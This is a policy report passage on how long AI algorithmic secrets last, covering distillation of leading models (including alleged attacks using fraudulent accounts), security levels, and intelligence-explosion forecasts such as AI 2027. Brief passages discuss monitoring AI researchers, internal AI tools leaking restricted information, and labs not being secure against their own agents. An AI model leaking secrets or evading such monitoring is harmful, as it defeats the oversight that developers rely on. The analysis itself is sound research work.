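Ideas can spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The team knew the broad design but few of the details. Its system scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute.

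Companies with similar resources may copy each other much faster. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch essay, heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. This is hearsay, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement. But if the account is roughly right, the lag of open models greatly overstates how long a secret would last against a frontier rival.

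Ho doubts that copying would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a developer that understood a new technique immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy from smaller developers, particularly those that publish their work.

#### Training on a leader's outputs

Ho considers training on a leader's outputs the most promising option for a developer with little compute, because it transfers abilities the leader paid to develop. He estimates that it could reduce the compute needed by several times, though probably not ten times, while preserving a broad range of abilities. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

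Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%. The method therefore works less well when the follower's model is smaller.

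In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Ho estimates that MiniMax alone could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Anthropic's accusations don't show how much the data improved the three companies' models.

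A follower that trains on a leader's outputs would still have to build its own training environments and run its own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of tasks.

Overall, Ho concludes that smaller developers can narrow a tenfold compute gap several times over but probably can't close it.

#### What happens when leaders restrict access

Events in late 2026 may provide a partial test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers' lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. The US government has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad, and Anthropic and other companies have strengthened their defences against rivals that train on their models' outputs. DeepSeek is reportedly among the developers affected.

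The nine-month figure is a projection, and in early December Raschka still measured the leading Chinese model as only three months behind. But that model came out in early November, so its developer may have done most of the training before the restrictions took effect. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing access to the leaders' outputs, because both happened at about the same time.

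## Expert judgement on what secrets are worth and how long they last

Comparisons of released models reveal little about techniques that only a company's own staff know. People who work at AI companies, or who regularly talk to those who do, have better information, and a few have publicly estimated what the secrets are worth. Their estimates differ greatly, partly because each is estimating the value of something different.

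### Worth more than a much larger cluster

The highest estimate comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large. He was thinking mainly of competition between the United States and China.

His case rests partly on a forecast that better algorithms would keep raising compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3x) a year, with further gains from techniques that get more out of a trained model. At that rate, a rival two years behind would need 10x as much compute to get the same result, and a rival four years behind would need 100x as much. By comparison, he thought US export controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs by perhaps 3x.

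He also expected developers to run out of useful text, after which a bigger cluster would no longer produce a better model. They would need a new approach, perhaps based on reinforcement learning or AI-generated data. If only one company had that approach, its rivals couldn't match it with any number of chips, so its value couldn't be expressed as a compute multiplier.

He thought secrets had mattered less before because developers published their main ideas until about 2022, and anyone with enough money could build a good model. He expected that once the leading companies stopped publishing, a few American ones would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked immediately.

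The leading labs haven't pulled far ahead, since the best open-weight models were only about three to six months behind on most measures in 2026. Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets leaked. But independent discovery and training on the leaders' outputs would also keep the gap small, so we can't judge from the gap alone whether he was right.

The new approach did arrive, as reasoning models, and DeepSeek and Anthropic each had one within six months of OpenAI's o1-preview. The secret may have been as valuable as Aschenbrenner expected, but it did not stay that valuable for long after OpenAI released a product that used it.

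### A hundred million dollars in a few lines of code

In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He added that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding, and he asked for more government help to prevent theft.

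Amodei didn't explain the $100 million figure. If it means the computing costs that a technique saves, the efficiency gain it implies depends on the budget. A technique that makes computing m times as efficient saves B × (1 − 1/m) on a budget of B. The next table works backwards from a saving of $100 million and assumes progress of 4x a year, which is Amodei's estimate.

| Compute budget | Multiplier that saves $100 million | Equivalent progress at 4x a year (original calculations) |
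|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2x | 6 months |
| $1 billion | 1.11x | 4 weeks |
| $5 billion | 1.02x | 5 days |

The budget in the bottom row is roughly what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. A company with that budget could have many secrets worth $100 million each and still be only a few months ahead. Amodei's figure is therefore also compatible with an estimate much lower than Aschenbrenner's.

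Aschenbrenner thought that protecting algorithmic breakthroughs was a much bigger issue than export controls on chips, while Amodei called those controls the most important policy for US national security. Amodei argues that more chips produce a better model however good the algorithms are. When algorithms improve, a billion dollars' worth of chips produces a smarter model, so denying those chips to a rival matters more.

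### Two and a half months of foresight

The lowest estimate is from Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he compares a job at a frontier company with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead. Company staff he has asked gave a similar median answer, though he hasn't done a proper survey.

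Shlegeris measures how much the information would help him make AI go well, which is very different from its value to a competitor. For example, a change to a training procedure could save a rival $100 million without teaching a safety researcher anything. He thinks the most useful inside information is about how companies train models to behave safely and what goes wrong when they do. He ranks advance knowledge of what new models can do second, and algorithms and architecture last. He believes no publicly known architecture change since OpenAI's first GPT model is important for understanding whether AI systems will share human aims.

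The figure is also lower because he already hears industry rumours, and researchers sometimes tell him things that sound like important proprietary information. Someone without those contacts would gain more from the job.

Shlegeris doubts that AI companies have many important algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are close behind theirs despite having less compute and worse data. He adds in a footnote that the developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models' abilities suggest.

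He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. It could then grow sharply if one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it safely ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models, and gossip might stop reaching outsiders. If research were moving eight times as fast, even an unchanged delay of 2.5 months would leave outsiders missing 20 months' worth of ordinary progress.

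| Source | Estimate | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | More than 10x to 100x as much compute | All the breakthroughs that separate leading American companies from a Chinese rival |
| Amodei | $100 million | One secret, probably to a company that trains large models |
| Shlegeris | 2.5 months of semi-public information | Everything an employee learns, for someone working on AI safety |

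### How long a secret stays secret

In RAND's study of how to protect algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine what makes a technique easy or hard to keep secret. Their evidence includes a workshop in May 2025 and related exercises with 20 experts, followed by eight interviews. They explicitly do not estimate what the theft of any particular technique would be worth, and leave companies to judge that, so the study adds no figure to this table.

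They describe six properties. The first four in the table affect how easily a technique gets out, and the last two affect how much it is worth to whoever obtains it.

| Property | Harder to protect, or worth more to a thief | Easier to protect, or worth less to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An idea that fits into a few sentences | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many engineers need it for their work | A small team can keep it to itself |
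| Medium | It exists in code, documents and people's memories | It exists in one place |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from the product | It leaves no visible trace in the product |
| Transferability | It works on many kinds of model and chip | It works only in a narrow setting |
| Shelf life | Nobody else will find or surpass it for years | Rivals will find or surpass it within weeks |

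Complicated techniques are hard to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how complicated a technique is and how valuable it is. The central idea of the transformer, for example, could have been explained in a casual conversation.

A company may not know how long its own secrets have lasted. For example, Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about DeepMind's 2022 discovery about balancing model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the discovery gave a 3.7x gain, which equals about 14 months of software progress at 3x a year. Once all three companies knew about it, it gave them no advantage over one another, though it could have given each of them a large advantage over everyone else.

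OpenAI made the opposite mistake with reasoning models, if what Shlegeris has heard is correct. It kept the method secret but wrongly assumed that other companies knew about it. By his account, the project existed by November 2023. OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later, and DeepSeek published its own version four months after that, so OpenAI kept the secret from DeepSeek for about 14 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A company that used such a technique only for its own research could expect to keep it secret for longer.

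How long a secret lasts also depends on the number of capable rivals. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025, Amodei estimated that three to six companies could build frontier models and had enough capital to keep doing so. Suppose there are five, and each of the leader's four rivals would take 12 months on average to rediscover a technique, with the same chance every month. On average, the leader loses exclusive use of the technique after three months, when the first rival finds it, but keeps its advantage over the slowest rival for 25 months. If the first rival to find the technique publishes it, everyone has it after three months on average. This calculation is original to this report and the 12-month figure is invented, but the last rediscovery would take about eight times as long as the first whatever figure is used.

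### What strong protection would cost

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could protect their secrets much better than they do. In 2024 he estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, although probably only dozens needed the key details of any given breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though employees have told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

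The comparison with trading firms is encouraging, but they don't sell a product that customers can query millions of times to train their own version. AI techniques may also be harder to confine to a few people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that many have to be shared widely among engineers before a company can use them.

They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person, team and computer system only the knowledge it needs. They set out five security levels, each with stricter divisions than the last and designed to stop a stronger attacker.

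| Level | Attacker | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Minimal |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Noticeable: formal compartments and monitoring of staff |
| 4 | A typical operation by a leading state, with 100 people and up to $10 million | Severe: isolated systems and limits on travel, remote work and publications |
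| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Extreme: no remote work on secret techniques, government-style vetting and possibly living on site |

Even the highest level doesn't guarantee protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a system that could plausibly claim to stop most attacks of that kind. The facilities and vetting would take years to prepare and might require government help, so a company would have to start before an intelligence explosion began.

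At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is a particular problem for AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas. Someone working on training data might never learn that a colleague's new optimiser had made a rejected dataset useful.

The experts disagreed sharply about whether protection on this scale would be worthwhile, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that protection would be very costly. Most of those with an intelligence background considered expensive physical measures essential against hostile states, while some from conventional cyber security questioned the need for them. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was much better qualified to judge how a state might steal a technique than how much the protection would slow research.

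#### How much slower research could get

Aschenbrenner argues that security is worthwhile even if it slows companies down. If it slowed every American company by 10%, he says, the country would still keep 90% of its algorithmic progress as a national advantage, whereas it would keep none if everything were stolen immediately. He calls this a tragedy of the commons because a company that accepted the slowdown alone would fall behind its domestic competitors.

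But 10% is his illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure, which could be much higher at levels 4 and 5. The leader would also keep some advantage without security if leaks took weeks or months to reach a rival.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose a leader starts four months before a rival with the same chips. Both progress at a steady pace, nothing leaks, and security slows only the leader's research.

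| Slowdown from security | Months until the rival catches up (original calculations) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 4 |

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the leader's advantage is largest about six months after automation. Security that slowed the leader's research by 10% would hardly matter over that period, but a 50% slowdown would use up the whole head start before the advantage peaked. Strong security makes more sense against a rival that depends on leaks, because slowing the leader's research then slows the rival's too.

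### Whether AI researchers would keep secrets better

Automation might make secrets easier to keep. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI workers with people on an extremely secret military project. A government could forbid those people to leave, monitor every conversation and interrogate them regularly, but few researchers would accept such treatment and many would work badly under it. A company can already do much of this to AI systems easily. It can record everything they read and write, and erase what a copy has learned when it finishes a task.

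It would also need fewer people, because a small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. Fewer employees would therefore know anything worth leaking. AI assistants could give the remaining staff the information each task required without showing them the whole project. Compartmentalization would then hurt productivity less, though a person or an AI system would still have to notice when ideas from different compartments belonged together.

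The essay considers several objections to the idea of a secret intelligence explosion. A company might need customers' interactions to train its models, and it would have to keep raising money from investors. Its data centres would be visible from space, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice, and more employees would want to speak out as the stakes rose. The author replies that the company could earn money from weaker models, and that a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. A reviewer of the essay doubted that companies would reorganise so quickly or override their employees' wishes. The author still considers a secret intelligence explosion plausible, but somewhat unlikely.

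Most of these objections concern hiding the explosion itself. Hiding the techniques behind it is easier, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show how the company trains its models. A company could announce that its research had become ten times as fast and still keep all its methods secret.

However, an automated workforce would make techniques easier to steal in full. When people do the research, some of the know-how exists only in their heads, so a thief who copies the files gets an incomplete account. With AI researchers, nearly all of it would be on the company's computers, and an intruder could learn from the same complete records that make AI workers easy to monitor.

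The AI systems could also leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access could pass restricted information to unauthorized employees. They also recommend controlling the use of secret techniques as training data. If a company trained its AI systems on its own past research, anyone who stole the weights would get skilled AI researchers that already knew many of its methods. Aschenbrenner most fears a theft of this kind just before an intelligence explosion, because a rival with enough chips could immediately start its own.

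So automation would probably reduce leaks through people but make a successful theft more damaging. The overall effect would depend on how well the company could secure its computers, including against its own AI systems. The essay concedes that recording everything an AI system does is not the same as understanding what it is thinking.

### What sharing would gain

The usual argument for publication is that researchers progress faster when they can build on each other's work and correct each other's mistakes. Aschenbrenner's favourite example of successful secrecy also supports this argument. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same property incorrectly and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. With no published result to check against, the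 German project turned to heavy water.

Aschenbrenner credits this secrecy with dooming the German bomb project. That may be too strong, since the project had other problems, but keeping a result from a rival clearly can prevent the rival from discovering an error. An AI company that works in isolation could also miss its own errors. If its AI researchers wrongly rejected a promising technique, nobody outside would know enough to correct them. The risk would be greatest if the company used thousands of copies of one model, because they might all make the same mistake.

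Secrecy could also keep dangers hidden. Shlegeris worries that AI companies will be most secretive when outsiders most need information, and that the public might learn of important decisions only after they are irreversible. A California law, SB 53, requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. If research were moving eight times as fast, two years' worth of ordinary software progress would happen between reports.

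Aschenbrenner sees secrecy as a way to make development safer. He argues that a leader one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety research during the explosion, while a leader one or two months ahead would have to race. This benefit depends on the leader spending its lead on safety, which outsiders would find hard to check if the company kept everything secret.

A company could publish some information and keep the rest secret. Most of what Shlegeris would like to know concerns safety methods and how models behave, and a company could disclose much of that without helping a rival train a better model. This would be harder with reinforcement learning, because outsiders trying to judge whether a model might deceive its developers want to know how the company combined safety training with training for ability, and a competitor would want many of the same details.

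## What scenario forecasts assume about gains and secrecy

Anyone writing a dated scenario of an intelligence explosion has to choose numbers that nobody has measured, including how much algorithms will improve and how soon rivals will get the improvements. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the most detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to take over AI research, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as this happens during 2027.

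AI 2027 forecasts the speed of progress and the security of OpenBrain's secrets in separate supplements, so readers can change one assumption and keep the other.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long AI would take to go from automating all coding to surpassing people at every mental task. The estimate holds training compute constant, so it is a forecast of a software-only explosion.

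They first guess how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI. They then shorten that time by the speed-up that AI would provide, which grows as AI approaches the next milestone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress | Time to the next milestone without AI (median) | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder and much faster | 5x | 4 years | 4 months |
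| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher and much faster | 25x | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | 250x | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, vastly better than any human | 2,000x | | |

The medians in the fourth column add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in about a year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Four professional forecasters consulted for the forecast expected the first step to take about seven months, and three of them expected the second to take a year.

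#### Why much faster coding gives only 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make the coding itself about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They estimate the overall effect by listing ways in which abundant coding labour could get more out of the same chips:

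- A company could give most of its compute to its best project for a while, since the team would no longer leave chips idle while it wrote code (1.5x to 3x).
- Researchers could redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2x to 2x).
- AI could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed experiments early (1.2x to 2x).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1x to 1.5x).

The estimate also allows for a loss of up to 20% because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Combining these guesses gives 5.8x, which is rounded down to 5x.

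#### Three estimates for full automation

The superhuman AI researcher milestone corresponds to full automation of AI research, so its speed-up is the one to compare with other forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it in three ways. Extending the list above gave 417x, which they reject because it "feels too high". A chain of survey answers gave 26x and a more direct survey gave 24x, so they settled on 25x. 417x is a poor summary of what they believe, although other researchers have quoted it as the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range.

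The chain of survey answers begins with the effect of scarce compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought frontier research depends more on compute than these researchers' work does.

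| Step | Effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast, with the same total compute | 7x | 7x |
| There are also 30 times as many researchers | 3x | 21x |
| All of them are as good as the company's best | 2.5x | about 52x |
| They are less diverse than human researchers | about 0.5x | 26x |

The final figure depends heavily on the adjustment in the first step. By this report's calculation, using the median answer of 60% would roughly double the figure, to about 50x, while using the most pessimistic answer, 20%, would reduce it to about 10x. (The formula for the first step gives 8x, not the stated 7x.) Six people's guesses about their own work therefore allow a fivefold range, before any uncertainty about the other steps.

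The 26x and 24x estimates support each other less than two independent estimates would, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers. That factor comes from a survey of eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors. The 24x estimate also relies on the survey of five researchers behind Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Davidson and Houlden turned those answers into 10x for software and settled on 8x, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the 10x by 2.5 because they assume AI researchers who are all as good as the company's best. Most of the difference between 8x and 25x therefore comes from different assumptions about how good the first fully automated researchers would be.

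#### Beyond the best human researchers

After full automation, further speed-ups come mainly from better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The eight people in the survey thought a company whose researchers all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent researcher as two such steps above the best human. Two steps multiply the speed-up by 3.25 squared, or about 10, which raises it from 25x to 250x.

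This is a reply to the argument from Amdahl's law that the slowest task limits the whole process. If AI chose experiments that were ten times as informative, a company could progress ten times as fast without running any experiment faster. The reply is sound in principle, but the estimated size of the effect comes from extrapolating the differences between people to AI systems that nobody has seen.

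Their value of r also comes from these guesses. They suppose that the field will have done the equivalent of ten years of research by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and that people would need another five years to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Total effort would then grow by half (0.58 doublings) while the speed-up grew fivefold (2.3 doublings), so r would be 2.3 divided by 0.58, or about 4. If the second stage took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3.

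Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the gap mainly to new abilities, which they think efficiency data understate. They argue that a chess champion who studied for billions of years would still lose to the best chess programs, and that an old training method might similarly never match a new one, however much compute it had. Davidson and Houlden double r to allow for more capable models, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider too little. But Kokotajlo and Lifland offer no measurement, and they accept that an r of 2 is within their range of uncertainty.

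They are even less sure how large the speed-up could get. It eventually reaches 1,000,000x in the scenario, but they say they put little effort into that figure because the story would be much the same if the speed-up stopped at 1,000x. They do think that 10,000x, the default limit on software efficiency in Epoch AI's GATE model, is far too low.

### How secrets leak in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain cannot keep these gains to itself. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the five RAND security levels but scores the protection of model weights and algorithmic secrets separately. A company reaches a given level for secrets if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing a tenth of its most important 10 kilobytes of recent research. That tenth is one kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph of text.

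Stealing the weights would mean moving about two terabytes a month. Dean writes that stealing algorithmic secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but his figures imply two billion times less. Staff can also remember the main ideas and reproduce them elsewhere. Dean thinks that in 2024 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to obtain important insights.

| Date | OpenBrain's security level: weights | OpenBrain's security level: secrets | Staff with access to key secrets | Of these, staff leaking to China | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's research speed-up |
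|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 2x | 1.5x |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 | 5x | 4x |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 | 25x | 10x |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 1,000x | 200x |

Dean bases the number of leakers on the Manhattan Project, where he estimates that about 0.5% of the thousand most important staff were spies. He assumes that the share rises to 1% in 2026. OpenBrain then cuts the number of people with access twentyfold in a year, which is possible because AI has taken over most of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicted this effect.

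A single spy could still be enough to leak the algorithmic secrets. Ten participants in a security workshop estimated a 51% chance that a group of 200 carefully chosen American researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person. In the scenario, the US government finds the last spy in August 2027 by wiretapping OpenBrain's staff.

The timetable for reaching level 5 looks optimistic. RAND's researchers thought the necessary buildings and vetting would take years, while Dean allows about 12 months, with government help, to raise the security of weights from level 3 to level 5. In another workshop poll, 15 of 27 people doubted that even a government with a budget of more than $100 billion could protect a whole frontier project to level 5 within six months. Dean's dates for secrets are also slightly inconsistent, with OpenBrain at level 5 by December 2027 in his table but in 2028 in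 his text.

#### What the thefts do to OpenBrain's lead

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in 2026, even though Chinese intelligence regularly obtains algorithmic secrets. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind.

The stolen Agent-2 weights can't explain all of DeepCent's speed-up, which is 10x by August, because Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a speed-up of only about 3x when it was new. The rest must come from DeepCent's own work and from leaked secrets, including OpenBrain's plans for Agent-4 and the design of its next model, Agent-3. The scenario doesn't specify how much each contributes.

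The story never describes OpenBrain's American competitors stealing its weights. In July 2027 they release models nearly as good as those OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind, or somewhat less if they have better models they haven't released. The rival that does steal OpenBrain's weights is therefore its closest competitor, despite having less compute than OpenBrain.

In August, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to DeepCent's shortage of chips. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, a company with half the leader's chips and equally good software would progress at about two-thirds of the leader's pace, by this report's calculation. DeepCent's weaker software would then account for part of the difference.

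Theft cuts OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent from six months to two by August 2027, but OpenBrain's software is further ahead than it was before the theft because its research is moving much faster. At its 2026 speed-up of about 1.5x, six months of work was equivalent to nine months of research without AI. The two months before August 2027 are equivalent to almost three years of research without AI.

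Dean also assumes that by December, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's research by 40%, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain's by 5%. A leader could therefore extend its advantage by sabotage as well as secrecy, though Dean based these figures partly on a poll of ten people.

### A later model with weaker feedback

The forecasters have since replaced the takeoff supplement with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). It treats coding and research taste as separate skills, includes experiment compute as an input to research, and lets the company's stock of chips grow.

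The new model also has a different test for acceleration. Suppose that AI has taken over all the research, and from then on only its research taste improves. If each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. The ratio between one doubling time and the previous one is

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

so b is below 1 exactly when r is above 1. The project now says that the old simulation used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, which are lower than the 4 in the supplement's text. They give a b of 0.64 and 0.78.

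| | *AI 2027* | New model, median case |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last (b) | about 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Equivalent r | 1.56 to 2.77 | 0.79 (original calculation) |

In the median case, better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project thinks most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. It based the new estimate on how fast AI has moved from weak to strong human performance on a range of other tasks. That is better evidence than a guess about how many years human researchers would need, though research taste might improve at a different rate.

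This test leaves out growing compute and further automation of coding, both of which make an explosion faster in the full model. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, so his forecast is not limited to a software-only explosion. The increase is larger for the three-year period, when new chips would have time to have an effect.

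The project also found errors in the older forecast of when AI would automate coding. That forecast implicitly assumed that software would not get harder to improve, so a constant doubling of research productivity would have doubled the growth rate forever. Correcting this and other problems moved the median case for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

The new model is less informative about secrecy than the scenario is, because it follows a single leading company, with no rival and no leaks. Kokotajlo writes that he no longer expects any company to have a lead as large as OpenBrain's, but this is his intuition and doesn't affect the simulation.

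### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) conclude in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff would arrive in mid-2027.

The forecasters were grading their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. The research speed-up matters most for an explosion, and it is further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. The overall grade is therefore better evidence that models have improved roughly on schedule than that the feedback loop is as strong as the scenario assumed. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled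 in speed is more relevant to the feedback loop. That is close to the 2x speed-up in the scenario for OpenBrain's algorithmic research in December 2026, although METR measured overall progress and attributed only part of the increase to AI.

Lifland and colleagues also made two changes to the model that work in opposite directions. One adds the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, a delay that Ord accused modellers of neglecting. This makes very fast explosions less likely. Halstead's personal forecast gives a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch even the fastest explosions to at least six months.

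The other change makes an explosion more likely. After seeing unpublished work by P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems' research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast that skill improves. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on P-Zero's tasks. But those tasks have answers that a computer can check, which is rarely true of choosing a research direction. Claude did much worse when Anthropic compared its suggestions with strong decisions by the company's own researchers.

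The scenario's assumptions about China and security have had mixed results. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and OpenBrain reaches security level 3 by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues see no sign of such a merger. They also doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic deserves level 3 overall, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. But they think the scenario's six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models is still about right. They cite a measured gap of about four months on Epoch's index but suspect the true gap is larger, because in August they saw no Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview.

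If security is worse than the scenario assumed and the gap is no smaller, leaks may have helped Chinese developers less than Dean supposed. Leaks may also have helped a great deal, with a shortage of chips cancelling the benefit. As in Gan's model, we can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap alone.

### Other forecasts of the gains

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describe a rapid scenario in which algorithmic efficiency grows 8x a year until it has improved a billion-fold, which takes ten years. Growth of 8x a year is only about 1.9 times as fast as 3x a year, so the scenario is rapid because the growth lasts so long, whereas in *AI 2027* nearly everything happens within a year. The total gain of nine orders of magnitude is well within Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 for the distance to the effective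 limit.

The difference in pace greatly changes how many months of progress a secret is worth. At 8x a year, a 10x secret is worth about 13 months. If progress would otherwise run at 3x a year but is sped up 25-fold, the same secret is worth one month. Both figures are this report's own calculations.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates a roughly 50% chance of a software-only singularity, in which r is above 1 after full automation. That is close to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimate and to the share of Tadepalli's simulations that produced an explosion. Davidson's 2023 model gave 65%.

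These forecasts are not independent. The forecasters read and cite each other, and Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario from July 2026, with several of the AI Futures Project's forecasters. A probability near 50% mostly reflects estimates of r that lie on both sides of 1.

Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI currently makes the labour in AI research 1.7 times as productive. The average estimate in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey was 4x, but the survey may have measured coding more than research as a whole, and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Under Greenblatt's estimate, research itself would speed up by less than 1.7x if the supply of compute for experiments didn't also grow.

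### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast | Speed-up at full automation | r or its equivalent | Ceiling | Does compute grow? | What happens to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 25x, later 2,000x | About 4 in the text, 1.56 to 2.77 in the simulation | Very uncertain; best guess is a speed-up far above 1,000x | Not in the takeoff supplement, but it does in the scenario | They leak until August 2027, then OpenBrain mostly keeps them |
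| AI Futures Project's later model | Varies between simulations | 0.79 from research taste alone | Progress levels off at the limits of intelligence | Yes | Ignored |
| Davidson and Houlden | 8x | 1.2 | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency | No | Ignored |

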